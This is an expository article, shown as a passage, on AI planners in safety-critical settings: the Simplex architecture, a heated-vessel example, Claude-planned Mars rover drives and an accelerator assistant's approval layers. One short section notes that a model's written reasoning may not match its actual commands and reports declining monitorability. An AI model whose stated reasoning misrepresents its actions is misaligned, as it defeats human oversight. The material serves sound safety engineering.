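# Transparent Planning and Constrained Execution for AI in Nuclear Plants, Industrial Robots and Other Safety-Critical Systems

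## What it means to show the plan and limit the action

Transparent planning and constrained execution is an approach to using artificial intelligence in nuclear plants, chemical works, factories and other places where a wrong action can injure people or destroy equipment. A program, often a learned model, proposes a plan that others can read and check before any equipment moves. Separate mechanisms limit what the equipment can do, whatever the plan contains. The argument for safety rests mainly on these checks and limits, which engineers can make simple enough to analyse, rather than on the learned model, which is usually too large and opaque to analyse.

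The name describes a combination of older ideas, not a standard. Programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal date from the late 1950s. The best-known scheme for limiting an untrusted controller dates from the mid-1990s. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, by Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, is among the papers that advocate keeping protective equipment separate from ordinary controls.

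The use of large general-purpose models for planning is new. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which these models help with perception, reasoning and planning but never control the machine directly. Independent checks apply to their outputs wherever a correct output can be formally defined. The paper is a research agenda that describes what engineers should build and prove.

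### The parts

The *planner* is the component that proposes what to do. It outputs a *plan*, an explicit sequence of actions that a person or program can inspect and that stays fixed once execution starts. For a heated vessel in a chemical plant, the plan might be to open the inlet valve, fill the vessel to a set level, close the valve, and heat for two minutes. The *executor* turns an accepted plan into commands to the equipment.

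Before execution starts, the plan must pass a *gate*, a check by a person, a simulation or a set of formal rules. The simulation may run on a *digital twin*, a model of this particular vessel that engineers keep up to date with its data and use to predict its behaviour. During execution, a *limiter* between the executor and the heater blocks or replaces any unsafe command. The *fallback* is the simple, trusted action that replaces a blocked command, such as switching the heater off. A *protection system* is equipment separate from the planner and executor that forces a safe state when the vessel reaches a limit. Here it could be a switch that has its own thermometer and cuts the heater's power. A *demand* is any occasion when a limiter or protection system has to act.

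The *safe envelope* is the set of conditions from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of conditions that are safe at this instant. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall two metres away has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

### When a plan counts as transparent

A plan shown on a screen is transparent only if a checker can read it, it covers every action that matters, and the executor carries out exactly what the checker saw.

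Whether a plan is readable depends on who or what is checking it. A program needs a formal notation in which every action has preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes). A validator can then step through the plan and find any action whose preconditions do not hold. People who are not planning experts need the plan translated into ordinary language, as *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) points out. Language models produce ordinary language more easily than formal structure. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) criticizes one earlier language-model planner for lacking a formal encoding of constraints and state changes. Without that encoding, the planner cannot guarantee that its plans are correct, and part of the work moves to resource-intensive repairs during execution. That may be tolerable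 in a web-shopping task, but in a chemical plant a faulty plan could cause a leak before it is repaired.

How well a plan covers the actions that follow depends mostly on its detail. "Prepare the vessel" is readable, but it may stand for a dozen valve movements, one of which vents steam into a room with people in it. No checker has seen the choices that a plan leaves to the executor. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language-model agents in industry, contrasts agents that plan first and then execute with agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last. The second kind copes better with surprises, but it has no complete plan to put through a gate at the start. Planning first assumes that conditions won't change and that the first plan was right. A workable compromise is to keep plans short and send every revision back through the gate.

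A system can fail the third test without anyone noticing. An approved line of text must be translated at least once before it becomes an electrical command, and Zheng and colleagues warn that information can get lost at each such boundary. *SPIN* (2026), which describes a wrapper that checks language-model plans for industrial maintenance, starts from the same concern that the machinery downstream may be unable to execute a plausible plan safely. Approval can also go out of date, because a plan approved at nine o'clock may depend on a fact that is false by ten. Fox and colleagues describe how ROSPlan, a planning framework for robots, handles this by collecting the facts on which the plan's preconditions depend, monitoring them, and notifying the planning system if one changes. Once such a fact has changed, the old approval no longer covers the plan, even if its text is unchanged.

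### "Why this action and not that one?"

A checker who can read a plan may still not see the point of it. Fox and colleagues give an example from electricity distribution, where a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The change was not needed at that hour, but demand during the evening peak would be too high for the network to be reconfigured then.

Someone who asks "why did you do that?" about such a step usually has an alternative in mind. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason for choosing the planned action over that alternative. In the procedure Fox and colleagues propose, the software follows the original plan up to the disputed point, inserts the action the person would have chosen, and plans again from the resulting state. It then compares the two plans on a measure the person cares about, such as cost, time or safety.

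However, the planner may undo the inserted action and carry on as before. Forbidding an immediate return to the disputed state helps, but the new plan may still rejoin the old one several steps later, in which case the explanation is the difference in cost between the two plans. The planner may also reach only a different goal, or find no plan at all.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the method to systems that mix continuous quantities, such as temperature, with discrete ones, such as whether a switch is on or off. Most industrial plants are systems of this kind. Each question becomes a constraint on a copy of the planning model. The constraint can bar an action, replace it with another, allow it only after a certain time, or allow it fewer times. The planner then works on the altered copy.

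The planner's answer to a checker is only as good as its planning model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) states that such explanations cannot directly address how the planner reached its choice. They bring the person's picture of the task and the planner's model of it closer together, but if the model contains a wrong heating rate, the explanation will be wrong even though it is clear and consistent. A checker should be especially careful with the answer "No plan exists your way". Sarwar notes that deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, undecidable for these mixed systems, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. When a planner finds no plan, the task may be impossible, or the planner may have failed to find a plan that exists. Large plans are also difficult to explain. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) predicts that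 they will need some form of abstraction, because a user may want only the important differences between two plans.

### A plan is not the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text can look much like a plan ("first I will fill the vessel, then heat it"), but the executor runs only the actual plan, which need not match the reasoning. Reading the reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to check the system, since a model can write a cautious paragraph about temperature limits and then output a command to heat for an hour.

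Written reasoning can still help a checker, because it may reveal a mistaken assumption or an improper aim behind steps that look harmless one by one. How much it helps depends on its monitorability, roughly how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable. Such a decrease weakens a gate that depends on reading the reasoning, but not one that tests the plan itself against rules or a simulation. A sensible design therefore approves the plan and uses the reasoning only as extra evidence.

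Even an accurate record of how a program reached its decision would not show whether the decision was good. Fox and colleagues make this point about conventional planners, whose algorithms their programmers understand completely. Retelling the algorithm's steps in plain language generally doesn't give questioners what they need, because an answer like "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of nearly every action in every plan.

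### Four places for a constraint

The earliest place to limit an AI's actions is the list its planner can choose from, because designers can leave dangerous actions off it. Tang and colleagues describe agents that pick from a predefined set of tools and cannot handle problems beyond it. Although this is a weakness in a general assistant, it is close to an advantage in a reactor. The list cannot rule out dangerous combinations, however. Closing a vessel's outlet valve and switching on its heater may each be legitimate, but doing both may burst the vessel.

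A gate can catch the combination because it can examine the whole sequence. A human gate depends heavily on how well people check plans, which is an empirical question, and a rule-based gate depends heavily on who wrote the rules. *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (2025) surveys safety modules for language-model planners, including some that express constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen. One of them, RoboGuard, uses a language model to turn general safety rules into such formulas. Checking a plan against a formula is exact, but the formula may be a bad translation of the rule.

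A gate checks the plan before execution using predictions, while the limiter works during execution with fresh measurements, so it can respond to events that nobody foresaw when the plan passed. The limiter needs a way to tell which commands are unsafe, usually a model of the plant.

The last constraint is the protection system, which has no access to the plan. It measures the plant and acts when a measurement reaches a limit. It is valuable because it shares as little as possible (sensors, software, power supply) with the rest of the system, since a shared fault could disable everything at once. Engineers can use failure rates to estimate how often it will fail on demand. A refusal at the gate only requires another attempt at planning, but the protection system may stop the whole process, so operators want the earlier constraints to keep demands on it rare.

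### The Simplex rule

The limiter has a well-documented precursor in the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the mid-1990s. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a well-known account of it in 2001, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

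*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and they also have a fast, complicated one that they cannot prove anything about. They let the fast program rearrange the list but give it no means of adding, deleting or altering items (a menu constraint, in the terms above). If the fast program finishes within a time limit, a quick pass through the list checks that the items are in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always a correctly sorted list, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

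Physical control is harder because often nobody can say whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives the rest "the benefit of doubt". Sha cites the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated new control software with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws can stabilise.

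The later literature made the rule precise. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) starts from the admissible states, those that satisfy every safety constraint. Inside them lies a smaller set, the recoverable states, from which the fallback keeps the system in that same set for ever. The recoverable set is the safe envelope. Call it E, and let N(x, a) be every state that action a might produce from the present state x, allowing for all the uncertainty in measurement and prediction. The rule is:

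Execute a if every state in N(x, a) lies in E. Otherwise use the fallback.

The system starts in E. The limiter permits an action only after checking that it leads to another state in E, and the fallback keeps the system in E by definition. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the system never leaves E. This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, which is why the scheme suits learned models that nobody can verify.

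The proof does need a limiter and a fallback that always run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that both must execute correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating system crash is enough to void the guarantee. Sha lists the same demands as properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

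Finding E can also be difficult, because someone has to establish in advance what the fallback can recover from. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by checking during operation, so that even the fallback controller needs no advance proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft, and the architecture provably prevents collisions even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. The checks must be computed within a time limit, however, and according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), designs of this kind revert to a stored safe course of action when time runs out.

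### A vessel at 92 °C

Suppose the vessel must stay below 100 °C. Its thermometer reads 92 °C and may be off by 1 °C either way, so the true temperature is between 91 and 93 °C. Heating adds 2 °C a minute. The fallback is to switch the heater off, which takes one minute to act, during which the temperature keeps rising.

If the fallback took over at a true temperature of 98 °C, the vessel would still climb 2 °C and reach 100 °C, which is too hot. The safe envelope is therefore every true temperature below 98 °C.

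Suppose the plan calls for three minutes of heating. That adds 6 °C and leaves the vessel somewhere between 97 and 99 °C. Part of that range is outside the envelope, and in the worst case the vessel reaches 101 °C before the fallback takes hold. The limiter refuses the command. Two minutes add 4 °C, for a range of 95 to 97 °C, all of it inside. The worst case is now 99 °C and the limiter allows it. In one line, heating for t minutes is acceptable if

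92 + 1 + 2 × (t + 1) < 100,

which gives any t below two and a half minutes.

A Simplex limiter that receives the three-minute command switches to the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes this kind of switch from filters that adjust a command gradually. A filter here could trim three minutes to a little under two and a half. Trimming disturbs the process less, but switching to one known action leaves less to verify, so the better choice depends on the plant.

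The model's heating rate can also be wrong. If the vessel holds less liquid than the model assumes, the heater might really add 3 °C a minute, while the limiter still predicts a rise of 2 °C a minute and allows two minutes of heating. From 93 °C, the vessel reaches 99 °C at the end of those two minutes and 102 °C by the time the fallback acts. Even with a perfect thermometer, it would have reached 101 °C. No component failed, and the limiter applied its rule correctly to a false prediction. With two minutes of heating and one of delay, the vessel can exceed the limit at any true rate of 2.34 °C a minute or more, which is only about 17 per cent above the model's figure.

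Checking more often helps up to a point. If the limiter repeats its calculation after the first minute, the thermometer, still reading 1 °C low, shows 95 °C, so the true temperature could be 96 °C. Another minute at the assumed rate would bring the vessel to 98 °C, outside the envelope, so the limiter calls the fallback and the vessel peaks at 99 °C. If the true rate were 4 °C a minute, the same check would come too late, because the vessel would already be at 97 °C and would reach 101 °C during the fallback's one-minute delay.

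The other remedy is to assume a worse rate from the start. If the assumed rate is 3 °C a minute, the limiter allows at most one minute and twenty seconds of heating. That is safe for any true rate up to 3 °C a minute, but it makes every batch slower. Somebody has to choose the assumed rate, because it cannot be derived from a proof about the limiter. Zheng and colleagues assign this work to testing, which can show where a formal model differs from the real system's behaviour. They add that thresholds set by testing are empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

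A second check doesn't help if it contains the same mistake as the first. A digital twin at the gate that also uses a heating rate of 2 °C a minute will wrongly approve the two-minute plan, just as the limiter does. The separate switch on the heater's power responds to a temperature and predicts nothing, but whoever set its trip point had to decide how far the vessel's temperature might still rise after the switch opens. That decision also depends on an assumption about heating. The *safety case*, the structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use, must include measurements from the real vessel to support that assumption.

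## Mars rover routes written by a language model and checked on Earth

Operators of a heated vessel can cut its power if they see a plan going wrong, but Mars rover drivers cannot step in like that, so they have to find mistakes before they send the plan. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes drawn by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates the rover for NASA, used the model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first drives on another world planned by an AI.

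### A drive nobody can interrupt

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance as 362 million kilometres, which a signal covers in about 20 minutes. A driver who spotted a hazard in a picture from the rover would be seeing it 20 minutes late, and an order to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. The rover averaged about 1.6 metres a minute during its two-and-a-half-hour drive on 10 December, so it would have travelled roughly another 65 metres in those 40 minutes. If drivers approved one step at a time, as the operators of a particle accelerator can, the rover would have to wait 40 minutes at every step.

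Drivers therefore write the whole day's commands in advance. *The Best of Both Worlds*, by Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues, describes the routine for Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed in 2004. The drivers prepared, reviewed and sent the commands for an entire sol (a Martian day), and the rover executed them during that sol. A typical day took more than 100 commands for each rover, and some days took as many as 500. A single bug could cost up to 400 million dollars, roughly the price of one rover. In 2009 Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

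### From orbital images to a command file

Human drivers normally sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. For the December drives, JPL's engineers gave that job to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having the model write and run software. A single request was not enough, so the engineers first gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to the model as context.

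Claude worked from high-resolution pictures taken by HiRISE, a camera on a NASA spacecraft orbiting Mars, and from terrain-slope data. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid a continuous path among them. Anthropic says the model strung together ten-metre segments, criticised its own route and revised the waypoints. NASA's published map of the second drive shows a coarser final plan, with seven waypoints, about one for every 35 metres.

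Self-criticism of this kind may remove some mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for a gate because the same model checks its own work using the same images.

Claude wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for the Spirit and Opportunity mission. The language is based on XML, a common text format that labels data with tags. Human drivers use the same commands, so JPL could run its existing checks on Claude's plan.

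### What a program can check in a command file

No program can reliably test an instruction such as "keep left of the ripples and stop near the big rock", because "near" has no precise definition. A formal command has a name from a fixed list, followed by values whose type and range the designers have specified. Maxwell and colleagues describe a sequence editor that contains the rover's entire command dictionary and the valid range of every value, so it can immediately flag a misspelt command or an out-of-range value. The editor is part of RSVP, a suite that JPL's *MER Interfaces* lists as the source of all robotic command sequences for NASA's Mars rovers, including Perseverance.

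Checks of this sort are fast but shallow. In one of Maxwell and colleagues' examples, a driver accidentally entered 0.1 instead of 1.0 for the speed of the rover's arm. Both are valid speeds, so the mistake became visible only when the simulated arm moved very slowly. In another, a command set the arm's five joint angles to values from which even an experienced driver could learn little, and the next command would have swung an instrument into the rover's own forearm. The simulation caught this because it runs the commands in order and tracks the rover's changing state.

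A formal language also helps here because the simulator can run the same commands that the drivers intend to send. *Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program* (2005) explains that the tool is linked to modules of the actual flight code, so drivers can rehearse a sequence before committing to it. The rehearsal is therefore close to what the rover will run, though the commands must still be translated afterward. For Curiosity, an older rover, a server on the ground converts the markup files into the binary messages sent to the spacecraft.

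### Half a million variables

Before sending Claude's commands, the engineers ran them through a digital twin of Perseverance and verified more than 500,000 variables of telemetry, the data a spacecraft reports about itself. JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the mission uses this simulation every day, and that the engineers used it to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route.

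The number indicates how much of the rover's behaviour the simulation covers, but it doesn't count the routes or kinds of ground that the engineers tried. The two announcements also don't explain what would have made a plan fail.

More importantly, the simulation can share the planner's mistakes, as the vessel's digital twin did. If its terrain model comes from the same orbital images, any rock missing from them will also be missing from the simulation. Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* describes how the rover crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in 2023. The straight line across was 520 metres, but Perseverance drove 759 metres, avoiding rocks that were absent from the orbital images.

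### The sand ripples

JPL's engineers made only minor changes when they reviewed Claude's routes. In one case Anthropic describes, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Claude had not seen the pictures from the rover's own cameras, which showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route more precisely there than Claude had.

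The drivers could improve Claude's plan without being better planners because they had a view from the ground. A reviewer with only the orbital images might have caught a slip in Claude's reasoning but would have had the same poor view of the ripples. Gate designers should probably worry less about finding a cleverer reviewer and more about giving the reviewer information the planner lacked.

If JPL had shown Claude the ground images, the first draft would probably have been better, and that may be the right choice. But the drivers would then have had no pictures that Claude lacked, so their review would have been less useful.

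JPL described the planning differently in its own announcement, saying that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on" and created the route without input from human route planners. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the correction for the ripples. They are also hard to reconcile with NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, which explains that the mission's drivers determined the first short stretch of the 10 December drive from images of the surface ahead. Perhaps JPL meant only that human planners use orbital images too. Anthropic's account is more believable on this point because it is more specific and because the company acknowledges that its own model lacked some of the data.

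### Between the waypoints

Once the commands reached Mars, the rover used AutoNav, its self-driving software, to find its way from each waypoint to the next. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how AutoNav takes images while the rover is rolling, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course around them. AutoNav is part of the executor, and it makes choices that no reviewer on Earth has seen.

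JPL restricts those choices with "keep-in zones", areas that the drive plan marks on the map. The self-driving software may pick routes only inside these zones, so the reviewers in effect approve a corridor rather than an exact track. NASA does not identify who drew the zones for the December drives. If Claude drew both the zones and the waypoints, one misreading of an orbital image could have put both in the wrong place. On 10 December, at least, the rover stayed very close to its planned track.

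AutoNav is better at avoiding rocks than sand. According to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), it finds geometrically safe paths, but geometry alone does not fully capture how a vehicle interacts with the ground, including how far its wheels may slip. A patch of loose sand can have an acceptable shape and still make the wheels slip. The rover might therefore not have handled the ripples well by itself, so the drivers' correction on Earth was more valuable than a similar correction for a boulder would have been.

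After a drive, the planners can replay the rover's decisions with Caspian, a tool presented in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. It displays the paths that the rover considered from moment to moment and shows why it chose one over the others. This is too late to change the drive, but the planners can learn whether their waypoints led the rover into difficult terrain.

### Putting the planner on the spacecraft

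Another way to deal with the signal delay is to put the planner on the spacecraft. NASA first tried this in May 1999 with Remote Agent, experimental software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days. Controllers on Earth sent it goals instead of detailed commands. One program turned the goals into a plan, an executor carried out the plan, and a third program compared the probe's behaviour with a model to diagnose faults. On the second day, the software failed to shut down the probe's ion engine as planned. Two parts of the executor were waiting for each other, a timing fault that testing on the ground had not exposed. Checking the plan would not have caught this fault, because the plan was correct. Controllers halted the experiment, and a shorter run a few days later met the remaining objectives.

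Perseverance began using software called On Board Planner on 5 October 2023, well before the Claude drives, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). Until then, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had fixed in advance. The software adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that this raised scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent. The software's decisions concern when the rover does things, so an error in them has different consequences from an error in a route.

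### How much two drives can prove

The two Claude drives add up to 456 metres, about one per cent of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by October 2026. Both went well, but two successes say very little about a failure rate. If every such drive had the same independent chance p of failing, the chance of two clean drives would be

(1 − p)².

That stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 78 per cent. Nobody has reason to think the true rate is nearly that high, but that confidence comes mostly from the simulation, the drivers and AutoNav, which all had long records before Claude was used. The drives tested Claude's routes together with these safeguards, so a considerably worse route might also have ended safely after the drivers had corrected it and the rover had steered around the rocks.

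A better measure of the planner would be how many corrections its routes need, and how serious they are, compared with human drivers' routes over the same ground. JPL has not published such a controlled comparison. The most quoted benefit, a halving of route-planning time, is also uncertain because it is the engineers' estimate of future savings from using Claude, reported by Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic does not specify whether the estimate includes time spent preparing the context and reviewing the result.

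Little further evidence had appeared by the autumn of 2026. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) cite only JPL's press release on language models planning Mars drives, which suggests there was no technical paper to cite. In their own simulated system, a conventional search program chooses the route and the language model only explains it.

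No later drive with waypoints from a language model seems to have been announced. When Perseverance broke the distance record for driving on another world on 11 October 2026, JPL gave much of the credit to AutoNav, which had evaluated the terrain for more than 90 per cent of the distance. JPL said that rover planners on Earth chose the waypoints. Verma (2026), JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, writes in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team is still exploring the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav.

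## A particle accelerator assistant whose plans operators approve

The Accelerator Assistant is a program in the control room of the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It turns typed requests into plans and scripts and, with an operator's permission, moves magnets. The laboratory chose to have it plan everything in advance, although accelerator operators see results within seconds and can stop a procedure halfway. Drivers of the Perseverance rover, by contrast, have to finish the whole plan before anything moves.

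The ALS is a ring in which circulating electrons give off X-rays and ultraviolet light for more than 40 experimental stations. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, write that losing the beam usually means at least 30 minutes of lost time, and sometimes several hours, and that a wrong magnet setting can damage hardware. The control system has more than 230,000 channels, which are named values that a program can read and in some cases set. For an unusual job, someone normally has to find the right channels and write a script by hand.

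### From a typed request to a script

The Assistant runs on Osprey, an openly available framework that Hellert and others at Berkeley Lab wrote for control rooms. In the version that ran the ALS experiment, Osprey first condenses the conversation into a short task description. A language model then checks each tool, such as those for finding channels, fetching archived data or running Python code, and decides whether the task needs it. Osprey passes only the relevant tools to the planner, which keeps the prompt short as a facility adds tools and limits the actions the planner can choose from.

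The planner writes the complete plan in a single call to a language model. Each step names a tool, an objective in plain words, the expected output, a test of success, and the earlier outputs it needs. According to the *Orchestrator Planning* page of Osprey's documentation, the software rejects a plan that names a tool that doesn't exist or data that no earlier step supplies. These checks cover only the plan's form, so a plan to move the wrong magnet passes if all its references are valid. The formal safety rules that some robot planners use could at least forbid particular actions.

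If plan review is on, Osprey waits for the operator to approve, change or reject the plan. When a step needs a program, the language model first outlines it, then describes the results it should return, and finally writes the Python code. Hellert and colleagues split the work this way because a single request for code tended to produce brittle or overcomplicated scripts. Software scans the code for risky patterns without running it, and an operator may read it too. The code then runs in a container, an isolated software environment with its own permissions. Each run leaves logs, results and a notebook containing the code, so a colleague can later see what the script did.

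### Planning first or one step at a time

Osprey's *Orchestration Architecture* also describes a reactive mode, in which the model works without a complete plan and chooses each step after seeing the last result. If a step fails, the model can try another approach, skip the step or report back to the user. Reactive mode suits requests like "find out why the beam is unstable", where nobody can list the steps beforehand. The documentation recommends planning first for production use and for tasks whose steps are well known.

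In reactive mode, the agent can also request approval, but one step at a time, so an operator may still see every action before it happens but not what comes next. Someone who approves "open the gap of this magnet" cannot tell whether the agent will close it again. Letting the agent skip failed steps is also more worrying on a machine than in a data analysis, because the skipped step might be the one that returns a magnet to its original position.

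### An hour of moving magnets

The published experiment concerned insertion devices, which are rows of magnets above and below the electron beam that make it emit light. Operators can change the gap between the rows. A physicist wanted to know whether the beam's height shows hysteresis, meaning that it depends both on the size of the gap and on whether the gap was widened or narrowed to reach that size.

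The request was for each device's smallest and largest gap over the previous three days, and for a script that would then move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, with 30 points across the range. At each new setting, the script would wait 5 seconds and measure the vertical beam size five times at 5 Hz. The Assistant divided the job roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | Access to the machine |
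|---|---|---|
| Time range | Turns "last three days" into dates | None |
| Channels | Finds the channel names for "ID gap" and "beam size" | None (searches a database) |
| History | Fetches three days of gap values | Reads the archive |
| Limits of the sweep | Runs Python to find each minimum and maximum | None (uses the fetched data) |
| Sweep | Runs Python to set the gaps and measure the beam | Reads and **moves magnets** |
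| Plot | Runs Python to draw beam size against gap | None |

Thirty points in each direction make 60 settings per device. Each takes 5 seconds of waiting and about 1 second of measuring, so one device needs

60 × (5 + 1) = 360 seconds,

or six minutes, plus the time the magnets spend moving. Hellert and colleagues put the whole measurement at about an hour, which leaves room for ten devices at most. With ten devices, a single approval of the script would release 600 changes of setting.

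Only one step in the table moves anything, but it acts on the results of the read-only steps. If the channel search returns the wrong device, the script will sweep that device. The search is difficult, and *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (2025) is devoted entirely to it. Errors in the archive matter too, since one false reading in three days of data could become the end point of a sweep. A read-only step is harmless while it runs, but an operator still has to check its output before a later step uses it.

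### Two separate permissions

Plan review in Osprey is optional. With planning mode off, a new plan goes straight to execution. Hellert and colleagues report that the ALS requires operator approval for all write access to the control system. This approval is a separate setting from plan review, so a plan at the ALS may start without anyone having read it, but an operator must still approve any script that moves a magnet.

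This protection depends on the facility's configuration. Osprey's *Human Approval* lists settings that require approval for all Python code, only for code that writes to the control system, or for none. It describes turning off all approvals as an option for development only. One example shows how a facility could relax approval for operators during the working day. In the version it documents, approval covers only running Python and changing the system's memory, so a facility that adds its own tool for moving magnets has to build approval into that tool. The project promises "mandatory human oversight for every hardware write" in its description of Osprey, but this is true only where the facility has set it up that way.

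If a facility requires approval only for code that writes to the machine, Osprey identifies such code by searching the script's text for known write commands. The search could miss a script that writes to a channel in an unfamiliar way, and nobody would be asked to approve it. The script should still fail when it tries to write, because it would run in the read-only container. The container's permissions are therefore the more important safeguard, and a facility should test them by running a script whose write command the search misses.

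### What an operator can judge in a script

An operator who knows the accelerator can check much of the sweep script without being a professional programmer. The channel names, end points, number of steps and waiting time should match the request. The operator may also know things that aren't in the code, such as that an experimental station is taking a measurement and its magnets should stay where they are. The rover's drivers had a similar advantage with the sand ripples.

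Omissions are harder to see. The physicist asked for each sweep to end at the largest gap of the past three days, which may not be the gap the device had when the script started. A careful script would record the original gap and restore it. The request also doesn't say what to do if the beam size suddenly grows or a device sticks halfway. A script that ignores both possibilities still does exactly what the physicist asked and looks tidy on the screen. Experiments on how people check plans would be needed to find out whether operators would notice these omissions.

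The approval screen can make this easier or harder. In one documented example, Osprey warns only that the code "modifies control system setpoints", which is true of every script that needs approval. In another, it lists each channel and the value the code will write to it. The list is much easier to judge, but for this sweep it would run to hundreds of lines, so the operator would need a summary by device.

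Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, suggest avoiding much of this reading by giving agents high-level tools that engineers have already written and checked. Their advice is based on experience at Argonne National Laboratory's Advanced Photon Source. An agent that needs a picture should call one tool with a location and a step size, instead of moving motors and opening shutters through separate commands. A "sweep this gap" tool could restore the original position every time, and the operator would have only a few values to review. But Hellert and colleagues chose the hysteresis measurement because it comes up too rarely for anyone to have built such a tool. Some jobs of this kind probably need new code, but a facility could at least build tested tools for the movements that recur in them.

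### What the channel limits enforce

After approval, Osprey compares each command with a list of permitted channels and with limits from the facility's safety database. It accepts a value v for channel c only if c is on the list and

minimum for c ≤ v ≤ maximum for c.

*Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) adds limits on how fast commands may arrive. This is sensible because a script can change settings far faster than a person at a control panel. These checks run after human approval, so they still block an out-of-range value that an operator approves by mistake.

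These checks form a simpler limiter than the Simplex rule, because the inequality above doesn't include the machine's present state. Suppose two magnets may each carry up to 10 amperes, but the beam survives only if their total stays below 12. Setting both to 8 passes both checks but loses the beam. Engineers could add a rule for that pair, but only if they knew about the problem in advance.

The limits probably mattered little in the hysteresis experiment. The sweep used gaps that the devices had already been set to during the previous three days, so an out-of-range value was unlikely unless the archive was wrong. More likely mistakes, such as choosing the wrong device or forgetting to restore it, stay within the limits.

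Two correct scripts can also interfere with each other. The Assistant lets users hold several conversations at once, and two people could each approve a script that moves the same magnet. Du and colleagues recommend guards that mark equipment as busy and refuse further commands to it. They also want an agent to have exclusive control while it acts, with the operator able to override it immediately.

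### When the plan changes after approval

Once an operator approves a plan, Osprey resumes that same plan without generating it again. This is the right behaviour, because a language model asked twice may well produce two different plans. But the approved plan doesn't contain the code. Its instruction is, in effect, "sweep each gap between the values found in the previous step", and neither the values nor the script exist yet. Operators can object to the job as a whole when they review the plan, but they approve the actual movements later, when they review the code.

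Suppose the sweep fails at the 17th point. Osprey can retry a limited number of times or make a new plan. If planning mode is on, the new plan goes back to the operator. Otherwise it starts unreviewed, and at the ALS only a new script that writes to the machine would need approval. One magnet is now partway through its range, but an operator shown only the new script might reasonably assume that the magnet is still in its original position.

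Even rerunning the old script unchanged could cause a problem, because it would start from a different gap and might record that gap as the one to restore. A cautious facility would make each approval valid for one run and show the operator where the previous run stopped. The underlying principle, as Du and colleagues put it, is that an agent's memory of an approval must never stand in for the authorization record. This matters in Osprey because the planner looks for a stored approval before it makes a new plan. According to the documentation, programmers should clear old approvals after use.

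### What Hellert and colleagues measured

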